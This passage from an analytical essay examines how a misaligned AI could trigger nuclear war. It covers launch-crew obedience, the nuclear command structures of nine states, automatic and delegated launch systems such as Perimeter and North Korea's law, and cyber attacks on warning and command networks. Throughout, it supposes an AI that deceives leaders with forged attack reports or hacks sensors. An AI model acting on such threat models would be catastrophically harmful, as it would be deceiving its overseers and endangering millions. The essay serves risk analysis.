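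Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). To protect participants from distress, he stopped them at 150 volts, the point at which the man first demanded to be let out. Of 40 people, 28 were willing to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's equivalent version. Of 30 participants who saw an actor refuse to go on, 19 were still willing to continue.

Other versions of Milgram's experiment suggest what might affect obedience in a launch centre. Far fewer people obeyed when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, or when two other apparent volunteers refused to continue. When two experimenters openly disagreed, almost everybody stopped. A launch crew also receives its order from a distance, but the order comes through a single chain of command, and the crew would not hear any disagreement among leaders.

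The comparison has limits. Some of Milgram's volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. They were also civilians who had never expected to hurt anyone, whereas launch officers have accepted the task in advance and may think they are defending their country. The crew's victims would be thousands of miles away, and Milgram found that people obeyed more readily when they couldn't see or hear the person they were hurting. On balance, these differences suggest that a trained crew would be more obedient than Milgram's volunteers.

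Survey results are more hopeful. When Charli Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst questioned active-duty troops in June 2025, about four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey unlawful orders, and only 9 per cent said they would obey any order. But recognising an unlawful order is much harder than knowing the duty. The troops most often gave harming civilians as an example of what they would refuse to do, and a launch crew can't tell from a plan number how many civilians a strike would kill.

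### Arkhipov and the Okinawa story

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force the B-59, a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo, to surface. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced instead.

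Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. In Arkhipov's own later account, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. In either version, Moscow had not ordered a launch. Arkhipov helped prevent an unauthorised launch, so his example doesn't show that an officer would refuse an authentic order from his government.

The Okinawa story is more relevant but less reliable. In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an account by John Bordne, a former airman with the American nuclear cruise missiles on the island. He said that on 28 October 1962 several crews received a launch order with valid codes. By his account, Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on duty, noticed that the forces were not at the highest alert level, which a launch required, and learned that most of his crew's targets were not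 in the Soviet Union. Bassett told the crews to wait while he asked for confirmation, and headquarters then told them to stand down.

Bassett died before the story appeared, and other veterans of the Okinawa missiles have said that nothing of the kind happened. If the story is true, authentic codes were not enough to make him launch. But he hesitated because he could compare the order with the alert level and a list of targets. A modern crew with only a plan number could not check the targets. If an AI had deceived the president about an attack, the alert level might well have risen before the order.

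### Two votes out of five

One captain's hesitation would probably not stop a launch today. Knight-Boyle reports that five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and that votes from any two crews are enough to launch. Blocking a launch from the ground would therefore require at least one officer in each of four crews to refuse.

Her source for the voting rule is a 2017 Bloomberg article, not an Air Force document, but it fits the National Park Service's account of the second vote. Blair's figures of 10 missiles, with 40 more as a backup, imply five centres per squadron.

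If each of the five centres independently has a 50 per cent chance of complying, there are 32 equally likely combinations of compliance and refusal. No centre complies in one of them, and only one centre complies in five. At least two comply in the other 26, so the order goes through about 81 per cent of the time. If each centre has an 80 per cent chance of complying, the order goes through 99 per cent of the time.

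The order is less likely to succeed if the probabilities apply to individual officers, since both officers in a centre must turn their keys. If each officer complies half the time, a centre complies a quarter of the time, and the order succeeds 37 per cent of the time. But if 80 per cent of officers comply, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

The Air Force has nine such squadrons, and a single squadron's missiles would be enough to start a nuclear war. If an order went to all nine and each centre had a 50% chance of complying, the chance that no squadron launched would be about 3 in 10 million.

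These calculations assume that crews decide independently, which is unlikely. They have had the same training, they read the same order and they may have heard the same news. If all crews would make the same choice, the chance of a launch equals the chance that any one crew complies, however many centres there are. The chance of a launch then falls from 81 to 50 per cent if each crew has an even chance of complying, and from 99 to 80 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance. A widely shared reason for doubt could therefore stop a launch that would go ahead if only a few crews had doubts of their own.

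The model also leaves out the crews' ability to try to block each other's launch, the possibility that commanders would replace officers who refused, and the Navy's backup launch aircraft. It is not public whether such an aircraft could launch the missiles if their crews were alive but refusing to. Above all, nobody knows the real compliance rate.

Submarines have less redundancy on board. Knight-Boyle says a launch reportedly requires four people: the captain and the navigation, missile and launch control officers. If each had an 80 per cent chance of complying, all four would comply only 41 per cent of the time. In practice, the captain might persuade a reluctant officer or find a substitute, and if the order failed on one submarine, the president would have others.

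### Obedience as a deterrent

Commanders have good reason to want crews who obey, because a country considering an attack on the United States will be deterred only if it believes that American officers would retaliate. It might risk an attack if it expected them to argue about the order. Senator Marco Rubio warned at the 2017 hearing against activists in the ranks who would disobey any order they disliked. Kehler feared that conflicting signals could cause confusion or paralysis in the forces at a critical moment.

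The same obedience would help an AI that had deceived the president. It would not have to persuade launch officers, because their training, the law and an authentic message would give them enough reason to launch. Some might refuse anyway, out of conscience or vague suspicion, but probably too few to stop the launch.

Knight-Boyle concludes that only the officers at the command centre that receives the order, and probably the STRATCOM commander, would know enough to refuse an unlawful one. They are also the last people who could check a misinformed order against the warning data. They would have to raise doubts before the launch message went out, and staff can send it within a minute of the president's order.

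## How nine nuclear-armed states arrange the decision

American launch crews would probably carry out an order from a president who had been deceived. But a misaligned AI that wanted a nuclear war could choose whichever of the nine nuclear-armed states was easiest to mislead.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares who may order a launch in each state, who else has to take part, and what happens if an attack kills the leader. The table builds on this comparison and adds later changes in China, Pakistan and North Korea. "None known" may mean that a state has no such arrangement or that it has kept one secret.

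| State | Who decides | Who else must act | Technical locks | Peacetime readiness | Launch on warning | Pre-delegated or automatic launch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Officers who authenticate and send the order; crews | Yes | Missiles ready within minutes | Allowed, not required | Apparently ended in the 1990s | Good |
| Russia | President | Probably the defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Yes | Land missiles ready within minutes | Allowed | Perimeter | Fair, but much of it is old |
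| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two authenticators; submarine officers | No PALs | One submarine always at sea | None known | Letters of last resort | Good |
| France | President | Probably the head of his military staff | Yes | One submarine always at sea | None known | None known | Fair |
| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably its chairman | Staff and launch officers | Special launch codes | Warheads long stored apart; now changing | In development | None known | Thin |
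| India | Prime minister | Probably the national security adviser | Unclear | Warheads long kept apart; now unclear | None known | None known | Patchy |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | A majority of its members; three holders of a divided code | Yes | Missile force does not hold the warheads | None known | Law allows delegation | Mostly officials' own accounts |
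| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister | Unknown | Unknown | None known | None known | Very thin |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but law allows a pre-emptive strike | "Automatic" strike if command is in danger; delegation allowed | Little beyond legal texts |

If an AI works by deception, what each person is allowed to question matters more than who is named in the table. This also changes if the leader is dead or unreachable.

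### What the second person checks

Every nuclear state except North Korea claims to have a two-person rule of some kind, according to Lewis and Tertrais, but the phrase covers different arrangements. The rule may require two people to enter codes or turn keys together, or a second official to verify the order alongside the person who gives it. It may also mean that the state sends one order to the missile units and a separate one to the people who keep the warheads.

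French procedure shows that a second official may have little role in judging the decision to launch. The head of the president's military staff reportedly has to enter his own code before the order goes out. One chain of command then carries out the order while a separate "security chain", usually a special unit of gendarmes, verifies it. One set of checks ensures that only the legitimate authority can give an order, and another ensures that the forces do exactly what he ordered, but neither would stop a president who ordered a launch because he believed a forged report.

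The British prime minister needs two officials, one military and one civilian, to authenticate an order. Lewis and Tertrais found that former officials "vigorously dispute" some historians' belief that the chief of the defence staff also had to add his codes. By custom, a prime minister would probably consult senior ministers if there were time, but only the prime minister has the legal power to give the order.

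In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff may have more power over a launch than their American counterparts. The president and the defence minister each have a briefcase called a Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has one too. A Cheget is a communication device, unlike the American "nuclear football", which stores strike options. The three men together prepare a "permission command". The General Staff, which holds the codes, then sends the launch order to the forces.

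It is unclear whether Russia's defense minister or chief of the General Staff could block a launch ordered by the president. Lewis and Tertrais think a launch may be impossible without both. If so, an AI would have to deceive three people in Moscow, compared with one in Washington. But all three would probably see the same warning data, so one false alarm might be enough to deceive them all. Soviet planners introduced the nuclear briefcases in 1985 to make sure an order would get through during a surprise attack, not to restrain the leader.

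Russia's nuclear briefcases are neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote that in the Soviet system, political leaders had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the force commanders together had the ability. If that is still true, Russia's senior officers could physically launch nuclear weapons without authorisation, but several of them would have to act together.

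India's official doctrine of 2017 describes a Political Council of senior ministers as the only body empowered to take nuclear decisions, but adds that the ultimate decision "rests solely with the prime minister". The political scientist Vipin Narang suggests that, in practice, the prime minister may not be able to release weapons without the national security adviser, who connects the politicians with the nuclear forces. The adviser also chairs a council that reportedly includes the intelligence chiefs. He could therefore both give the prime minister the reason for an order and authenticate that order, which would make him less likely to catch a mistake in his own advice.

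Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so the evidence about its launch procedures is the weakest of the nine. An arrangement from 1967 reportedly requires the prime minister to involve at least one other authority, probably the defence minister. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that the army chief, and later the head of the air force, also had a role, and that a launch needed three keys. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether he was right. They also note that Israeli prime ministers often serve as their own defence ministers, which might leave nobody in the second role.

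### Pakistan's committee

Pakistan has the most elaborate committee. Its National Command Authority dates from 2000, and the prime minister has chaired it since 2009. In 2019 it had nine members: the prime minister, four other ministers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force. The members also sit as an Employment Control Committee, which would decide on nuclear use. They are supposed to reach consensus, but a majority is enough if they can't.

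Lewis and Tertrais count five civilians and four officers on this committee, plus the officer who runs the Strategic Plans Division, the military body in charge of the weapons. Even if he has a vote, the split is five to five, so the officers could block a decision but would need one civilian to win a vote. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the military would be the real decision-maker because it has a majority. The military may still be the real decision-maker, because Pakistan's army has often been stronger than its elected governments.

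A former official of the Strategic Plans Division said that, below the committee, three people each hold part of the code that enables a weapon. Like other locks, the divided code guards against an unauthorised launch but not against one the committee orders on a mistaken belief.

A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the committee's members seem less likely to judge independently. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of the defence forces as well, ranking above the navy and air force chiefs. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister still has the formal role in nuclear decisions. But if the other officers now follow Munir, an AI that convinced him would gain most or all of the military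 votes, and perhaps some civilian ones.

A 2010 Pakistani act also lets the committee's chairman, in consultation with the other members, delegate powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, who may pass them further down. In the early 2000s, Pakistani planners had said they did not intend to delegate. The act means the government could delegate the power to launch without a new law, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so. One of the two posts has since been abolished, which makes it less clear who would receive that power.

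Lewis and Tertrais group Pakistan with Britain, India and Israel as parliamentary systems, in which one person would not, in practice, decide alone. They contrast these with the presidential systems of the United States, France and Russia, which favour speed. They found little evidence that adversaries take a deterrent less seriously when a committee controls it, which weakens the usual defence of giving the American president sole authority.

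### Warheads in storage

In 2019, China still kept its warheads apart from its missiles. The analyst Gregory Kulacki, whom Lewis and Tertrais cite, says that the two were under different commands and that the leadership would send a separate order to each. This separation was a safeguard even if Chinese leaders believed a false report of incoming missiles, because their forces would have had to bring out the warheads and mount them before launching. If that took longer than the supposed missiles' flight, the absence of any impact would have shown that the report was false before China could launch.

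It is not clear who would order a Chinese nuclear launch. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which formally commands the nuclear forces. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and was the only civilian among its seven members in 2019. Lewis and Tertrais therefore think the decision would probably be his, although he might consult the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest political body.

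Several steps in a Chinese launch need at least two officers, and the launch aborts automatically if any step fails verification. But the missile force also practises "skip echelon", in which a higher headquarters sends orders straight to the launch units. This saves time in a war but also reduces the number of officers who would see an order and might question it.

China now appears to be giving up some of the delay. It has built early-warning satellites and hundreds of new missile silos, and the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move towards launch on warning, which the Chinese military calls "early-warning counterstrike". These reports describe a rival's secret plans, so they deserve some caution. Commercial satellite pictures show the silos, but not whether the missiles in them have warheads.

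The details are unclear, but a state can't launch before the enemy's missiles land if its own warheads are in storage, so China would have to keep at least some of them mounted on missiles. Its leaders would then have the same few minutes to decide as an American president, with a newer warning system and much less practice. They would make this change out of fear that an American first strike might destroy missiles that were not ready to launch.

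Submarines lead to the same problem, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads. India commissioned its first home-built missile submarine in 2016. For years civilian agencies had held India's warheads until an order came, but the 2017 doctrine puts all warheads and delivery systems under the military's Strategic Forces Command. Analysts quoted by Lewis and Tertrais said this would be a real change if accurate. In Pakistan, the missile force did not control warheads in peacetime.

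Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems is probably the best protection of any compared here against a false warning outside a crisis. Even if everyone in the chain of command believes the warning, the need to mount the warheads leaves time to discover the mistake. Separate storage would help less in a long crisis, since a government that expected war would probably mount its warheads early. An AI that first created such a crisis could therefore remove much of the delay before sending a false report.

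### Perimeter

A decapitation strike kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Governments that fear one have looked for ways to retaliate without their leaders. The best known is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia inherited.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviet system worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who could launch rockets that would transmit the order to the nuclear forces.

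According to Lewis and Tertrais, somebody has to activate Perimeter, and a person remains in the loop. Many writers call the system Dead Hand and describe it as automatic, but Lewis and Tertrais reserve that name for a fully automatic version that Soviet designers conceived in the 1980s and never put into service. Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from a few former insiders and concerns the Soviet period, so its present condition is uncertain.

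The officers in the bunker are a weak check. They would know that nuclear weapons had exploded and that Moscow was silent, but they could not ask anyone why. Although they could refuse to send the order, their whole job is to act in that situation, and the evidence would fit the war they had trained for.

On the other hand, Perimeter requires better evidence than launch on warning does. The ground shaking and radiation from an explosion on Russian soil are much harder to fake than a few radar tracks. The system may also make a Russian president less likely to act on a false alarm. He doesn't have to launch within minutes to be sure of retaliation, because his forces can still retaliate after his death, though a president might not actually wait for that reason.

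An AI trying to exploit Perimeter would therefore need a real nuclear explosion, or sensors that reported one, while the system was on and communications had failed. These conditions would be hard to meet together, though a war that had already gone nuclear might meet them. The last human check would then be a few officers with less information than anyone above them in the chain of command.

### Letters of last resort

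Since 1972 each new British prime minister has written four letters of last resort, one for the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Officials have offered prime ministers options including retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

British submarines don't have the locks known as permissive action links, and a British crew, unlike an American one, carries everything it needs to launch. The captain and the executive officer open a safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that such locks were "not relevant" to submarines because several people have to act together.

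That argument addresses the risk of a captain going mad, but not the risk of a whole crew wrongly believing that Britain has been destroyed. Without a lock, the crew can launch without confirmation from outside the submarine.

Yet the letters have a great advantage over a decision made in a crisis, because the prime minister writes them in peacetime, when nobody is reporting incoming missiles. The prime minister may write "do not retaliate", and a submarine commander with that instruction would be under orders not to fire even if somebody had completely deceived him about his country's fate. The contents are secret, so an AI trying to cause a launch could not count on the prime minister having ordered retaliation. The commander would also have no reason to hurry, because his submarine would be hidden and the missiles he was avenging would already have landed.

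To keep a politician in charge, Britain also lets the prime minister secretly appoint up to three deputies, in a fixed order, with authority over nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the head of the air force's Strike Command could retaliate on his own only if there had been a nuclear attack and nobody could reach the prime minister or the deputies. This was the kind of pre-delegation that American presidents once gave their commanders.

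### North Korea's "automatic" strike

A North Korean law of September 2022 orders a nuclear strike if an attack by hostile forces endangers the system that commands the country's nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", under an "operation plan decided in advance". A 2013 law had required a final order from the supreme commander.

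South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, and the law is meant to convince it that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. The law also offers Kim a way out of a dilemma. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes his need to balance a usable nuclear arsenal against a "highly personalized governing system". If only Kim can order a launch, an enemy could prevent one by killing him, but letting others order it would mean giving up his sole control of the weapons.

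Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means in North Korea's nuclear law, and nobody outside the country has shown that a machine would launch anything. Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear*, thought the law might let a designated senior official authorise a strike after Kim's death. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* warns that reading delegation into the clause may go too far, since on its face it describes forces carrying out an existing plan. If Panda is right, an official would still have to decide whether to strike, whereas on the other reading the units might only have to establish that the condition for launching had been met.

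Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution, which became public in May 2026, gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and explicitly lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the first time that North Korea has mentioned delegation. It summarises the article as saying that Kim "should" delegate, but its own translation has "may", as does 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026). The difference is important because "may" lets Kim keep the power to himself until he decides otherwise.

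38 North thinks the article probably makes public a plan North Korea has had for years. That seems likely, since a regime that fears decapitation is unlikely to have waited until 2026 to plan for it. Some news coverage confused the two documents. Fox News presented the "automatically and immediately" clause as part of a revised policy, although the 2022 law already contained almost the same words.

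North Korea may also have different launch procedures for its short-range and long-range weapons. National Defense University's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* suggests some delegation to front-line units that have short-range weapons, and something closer to an automatic response for the long-range ones. Mobile launchers that hide in remote areas could lose contact with the capital, which gives Kim a practical reason to let their commanders decide. Doing so would also increase the number of people who could launch a nuclear weapon if they were deceived.

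The condition in North Korea's 2022 law is much looser than the one for Perimeter, the Russian system, which requires both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The law requires only an attack that puts the command system "in danger", and the attack need not be nuclear. A conventional missile strike near a command bunker might meet this condition, as might a false report of one during a communications failure. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that the clause will increase the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation. The size of the increase depends on whether officers would follow the law or wait for Kim, since officers who have spent their careers under a dictator might be slow to start a nuclear war without him.

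### Successors who can still say no

Some states prepare for the leader's death by naming a successor. In France, the president of the Senate would take over with full power to order a nuclear strike, and the government as a whole is next in line. France also has secret arrangements for an emergency. A reserve communications network with antennas hung from balloons would help carry the order if the normal network failed. India has announced alternative chains of command, and an official source there describes a second command authority that would replace the first. Pakistani officials told Lewis and Tertrais that six civilian authorities would have to be out of action before the prime minister's power passed to a soldier.

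These arrangements still require a person to decide whether to launch, so they keep a check that a standing order removes. The new leader might judge poorly, since he would take over during an apparent attack, perhaps without ever having practised. But he could ask questions and choose to wait. China has no known procedure of this kind, and its leader's three main offices have different deputies. Lewis and Tertrais expect that his sudden loss would set off a succession crisis.

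### Automatic launch as a threat

A state might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist, compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up control in a similar way. A human might not carry out a suicidal threat, but a computer does not take the consequences into account unless somebody has programmed it to.

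Researchers tested the idea in three experiments with British participants, who read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or attack aircraft against his forces there, and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it did. In one version, he would make the final decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

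The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled one. Of the first group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the second. The first group also put the chance of a mistaken launch over 13 points higher.

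The wording may have helped, because participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence in a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment used 117 members of Parliament, who are closer to real decisions. They did not find the automated threat more credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, with no significant difference. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought the public would more easily forgive them for backing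 down.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the result as showing that automation made the threats more credible and more effective. They acknowledge later in the piece that automation did not make the threats more credible to the politicians. The effects were also modest. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government could hardly prove that without revealing how the system worked, and it might prefer to bluff.

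Still, a modest effect might tempt a leader who was losing a war. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they think most leaders would avoid it. They think it would appeal most to leaders who feared a decapitation strike, rapid defeat or a stronger conventional army. Seven nuclear states have publicly supported human control, but the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists no such statements from Israel or North Korea.

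In the survey's scenario, once the system was on, an AI that wanted a nuclear war could start one without persuading anyone in Russia. False sensor reports of NATO aircraft would be enough, and so would real aircraft sent by NATO.

### Who would have to be wrong

When the leader is alive and in contact, a mistaken launch seems to require fewer people to be wrong in North Korea than in any other nuclear-armed state. Kim decides, no law gives anybody a veto, and his officials have good reason not to contradict him. An AI might find it hard to get false information to him because so few people can reach him. But if it succeeded and he ordered a launch, little would stop the order.

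The United States, France and Britain also let one person decide, but the pressure to decide quickly differs. All British weapons are on submarines, and France relies on submarines too, so neither leader has to launch before an attack lands. A French president could wait an hour and still retaliate. The American president could usually wait too, but is under more pressure because US land-based missiles are vulnerable. In Russia three people may have to agree, but they might have to do so within minutes and from the same set of data, which would weaken the safeguard.

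The number of people involved in a launch decision can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a state is protected against deception. One prime minister with a day to decide may be harder to deceive than three officials with ten minutes, because a day is long enough to expose a false report. By this standard, China's old practice of storing warheads separately from missiles protected it better than its commission did, and its new silos may reduce that protection more than any change in the commission's membership.

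Some states have prepared for a strike that kills or cuts off their leaders by making retaliation depend less on someone who could stop it, which makes retaliation more certain. Russia's Perimeter system moves the decision from the president, who might doubt a report of an attack, to officers in a bunker. Britain's letters of last resort pass it to a submarine commander who cannot consult the prime minister. North Korea's law may remove the decision altogether.

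Hidden submarines, backup communications and a clear line of succession help a state retaliate after a first strike without giving a machine or a junior officer the power to launch. These measures cost more than writing automatic or delegated launch into law, and they may be out of reach for a poor country with a small arsenal. North Korea has few other ways to ensure that it could retaliate if its leader were killed.

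An AI could also exploit fear of decapitation before any attack seemed to have begun. A forged report that an enemy planned to kill the leadership might lead a Russian president to switch on Perimeter, or Kim to delegate his authority. Either leader might see this as a precaution, since he would not be ordering a launch. It is easier to convince a frightened leader that an attack is possible than that one is under way, and once he had taken this step, the AI would have to deceive only his subordinates.

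## What breaking into computer systems would achieve

A misaligned AI might also try to break into the computers that nuclear forces depend on. How much this would help it start a war depends on what it could do once inside. It might try to block a launch, corrupt the data that warn of an attack, disrupt communications between leaders and their forces, or cause a launch, which is the hardest of these.

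Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, divides attacks on nuclear systems into "enabling" ones, which help to bring about a launch or explosion, and "disabling" ones, which stop the weapons from working properly. He counts false warnings of an attack as enabling. Futter (2019), in *Managing the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, expected governments mostly to disable an enemy's weapons, and terrorists and other non-state groups to be more interested in causing a launch or making a crisis worse. He thought governments would be more capable because they have more time and money. An AI that wanted a nuclear war would have the same aim as the terrorists, but it might be as capable as a government.

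### Causing a launch

To launch a missile, an intruder would first have to reach its controls, and Futter thinks nuclear command networks are almost certainly physically separate from the internet. The intruder would also need an unlock code that isn't kept at the weapon, and would have to bypass or trick the officers who turn the keys.

Keeping a system off the internet protects it well but not completely. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. An employee probably carried it in unknowingly. But Stuxnet took years of work and close study of the plant, and causing a launch would be harder, because a centrifuge can break in many ways while a nuclear weapon works only if a long series of steps all go right.

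The closest public case to a hacked launch involved a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, described it in Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a reprint of his New York Times article. Military officials told him that the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s that outsiders might have been able to take control of the transmitter. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would confirm any unexpected order through a second source before accepting it. Even before that change, control of the transmitter would not have given an intruder the codes that make an order authentic.

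### Blocking a launch

Blocking a launch is easier, because a single fault may be enough. On 23 October 2010, F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles, for about 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who said that one launch control centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reports that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and that the same type of part had failed at two other centres in the late 1990s.

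Officials found no sign of hacking and said there was no possibility of an accidental launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). But Blair wrote that the crews could neither have fired the missiles nor seen whether an enemy was trying to fire them. On the worry about firing, officials replied that an airborne launch centre could have taken over. Both accounts can be true, since Blair was describing the crews on the ground.

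Barack Obama ordered a search for similar weaknesses. Officials involved told Blair that the search found several, including one that might have let hackers disable Minuteman missiles for days or weeks.

The 2010 failure cut off 50 missiles but brought none of them closer to launch. An AI trying to start a nuclear war would gain little from such a failure alone, because the affected missiles couldn't be fired. It would gain more if the failure frightened the missiles' owner or tempted an enemy to attack.

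### False warnings and broken links

An intruder who made a false attack appear on the warning screens would not need launch codes, because the president, believing the attack was real, could use them to order a launch. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." A test scenario in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 each accidentally caused the warning system's computers to report a Soviet attack. An intruder might imitate these accidents, but the false data would still have to get past the two-sensor rule and the officers' calls to the sensor sites.

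The best-known report of tampering with a warning system comes from 2007, when Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria. The aircraft had no special protection against radar, yet Syria's air defences did not detect them, reportedly because Israel had manipulated the radar system electronically. The method remains unclear, and an air-defence radar is not a nuclear warning network. But if leaders believe that hackers can hide an attack, a warning system that shows no attack will no longer reassure them. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of* (2023) raises this possibility as well as the more obvious one of a fake attack.

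Disrupting communications is probably the easiest attack, because the intruder doesn't have to convince anyone that a false message is real. It could cut commanders off from their orders and the president from advisers. In the United States this would usually make a launch less likely, since the forces have to wait for an order. It would be more dangerous in Russia if Perimeter were switched on, because losing contact with the leadership is one of that system's conditions for allowing a launch. Its sensors would also have to report a nuclear explosion.

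### What official reviews found

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US defense secretary, spent 18 months studying how well the armed forces could withstand hacking. Its *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) reported that nobody had assessed most of the country's nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles. Kehler, then the STRATCOM commander, said he was confident that the systems had no significant weakness, but admitted that "we don't know what we don't know".

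The board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those at the bottom exploit known weaknesses, and those in the middle can discover new ones. The top two tiers can create weaknesses in well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with parts before the buyer receives them, but this can take years and billions of dollars. In 2013 only a few countries could do it, including the United States, China and Russia.

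The board expected deterrence to keep working "only because" the most capable attackers were a few states with much to lose, which the United States could probably identify after a major attack. This argument doesn't hold for a misaligned AI with comparable skills, because it would have no cities to lose and, if it wanted a nuclear war, would welcome retaliation.

However, the board mainly worried that nuclear weapons would fail to work when ordered, and it did not show that a hacker could launch one. Its findings are 13 years old, and Congress has since required the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of its nuclear command systems every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress also ordered an independent review of risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications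 Cybersecurity* (2026), announced in January, is meant to assess how well the Pentagon has reduced the risks to its high-risk systems.

### Replacing the old equipment

Old equipment can be hard to hack because it has few connections to other systems. Kehler told Congress in 2013 that much of the command system was old and in some cases "point to point, hard-wired", which made an attack from outside very difficult. A former official told Futter that Britain's "nuclear firing chain is protected precisely because it is so outdated".

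The United States is modernising almost all of its nuclear forces. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* summarises a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that current warheads contain little information technology at risk because they are old, but that warheads entering service after 2030 may contain more. The agency responsible for the warheads was still trying to list potentially vulnerable systems. Its sites could have hundreds of thousands of computerised manufacturing and control systems.

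The Pentagon wants to use more commercial technology in the nuclear command system, and officials have discussed linking it more closely with the systems that control conventional forces. Each new connection would give attackers another possible way in. In 2017 the Defense Science Board advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default", Federal News Network reported.

Keeping the old equipment is not a safe alternative, because it wears out, becomes harder to repair, and can fail without being hacked, as it did at F.E. Warren. Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the Air Force, cited rivals' advances in cyber warfare as one reason modernisation is necessary. New systems can have better defences, but only if their builders make security a priority. The changeover is also risky, because the Air Force has to keep the Minuteman missiles working while it introduces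 their replacement, the Sentinel. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the transition.

Modernisation probably does more to expose sensors and communications than to make a remote launch possible. A US law passed in December 2024 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. As long as the military follows that principle, an intruder in a new network would still need people to turn the launch keys.

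### AI hackers in 2026

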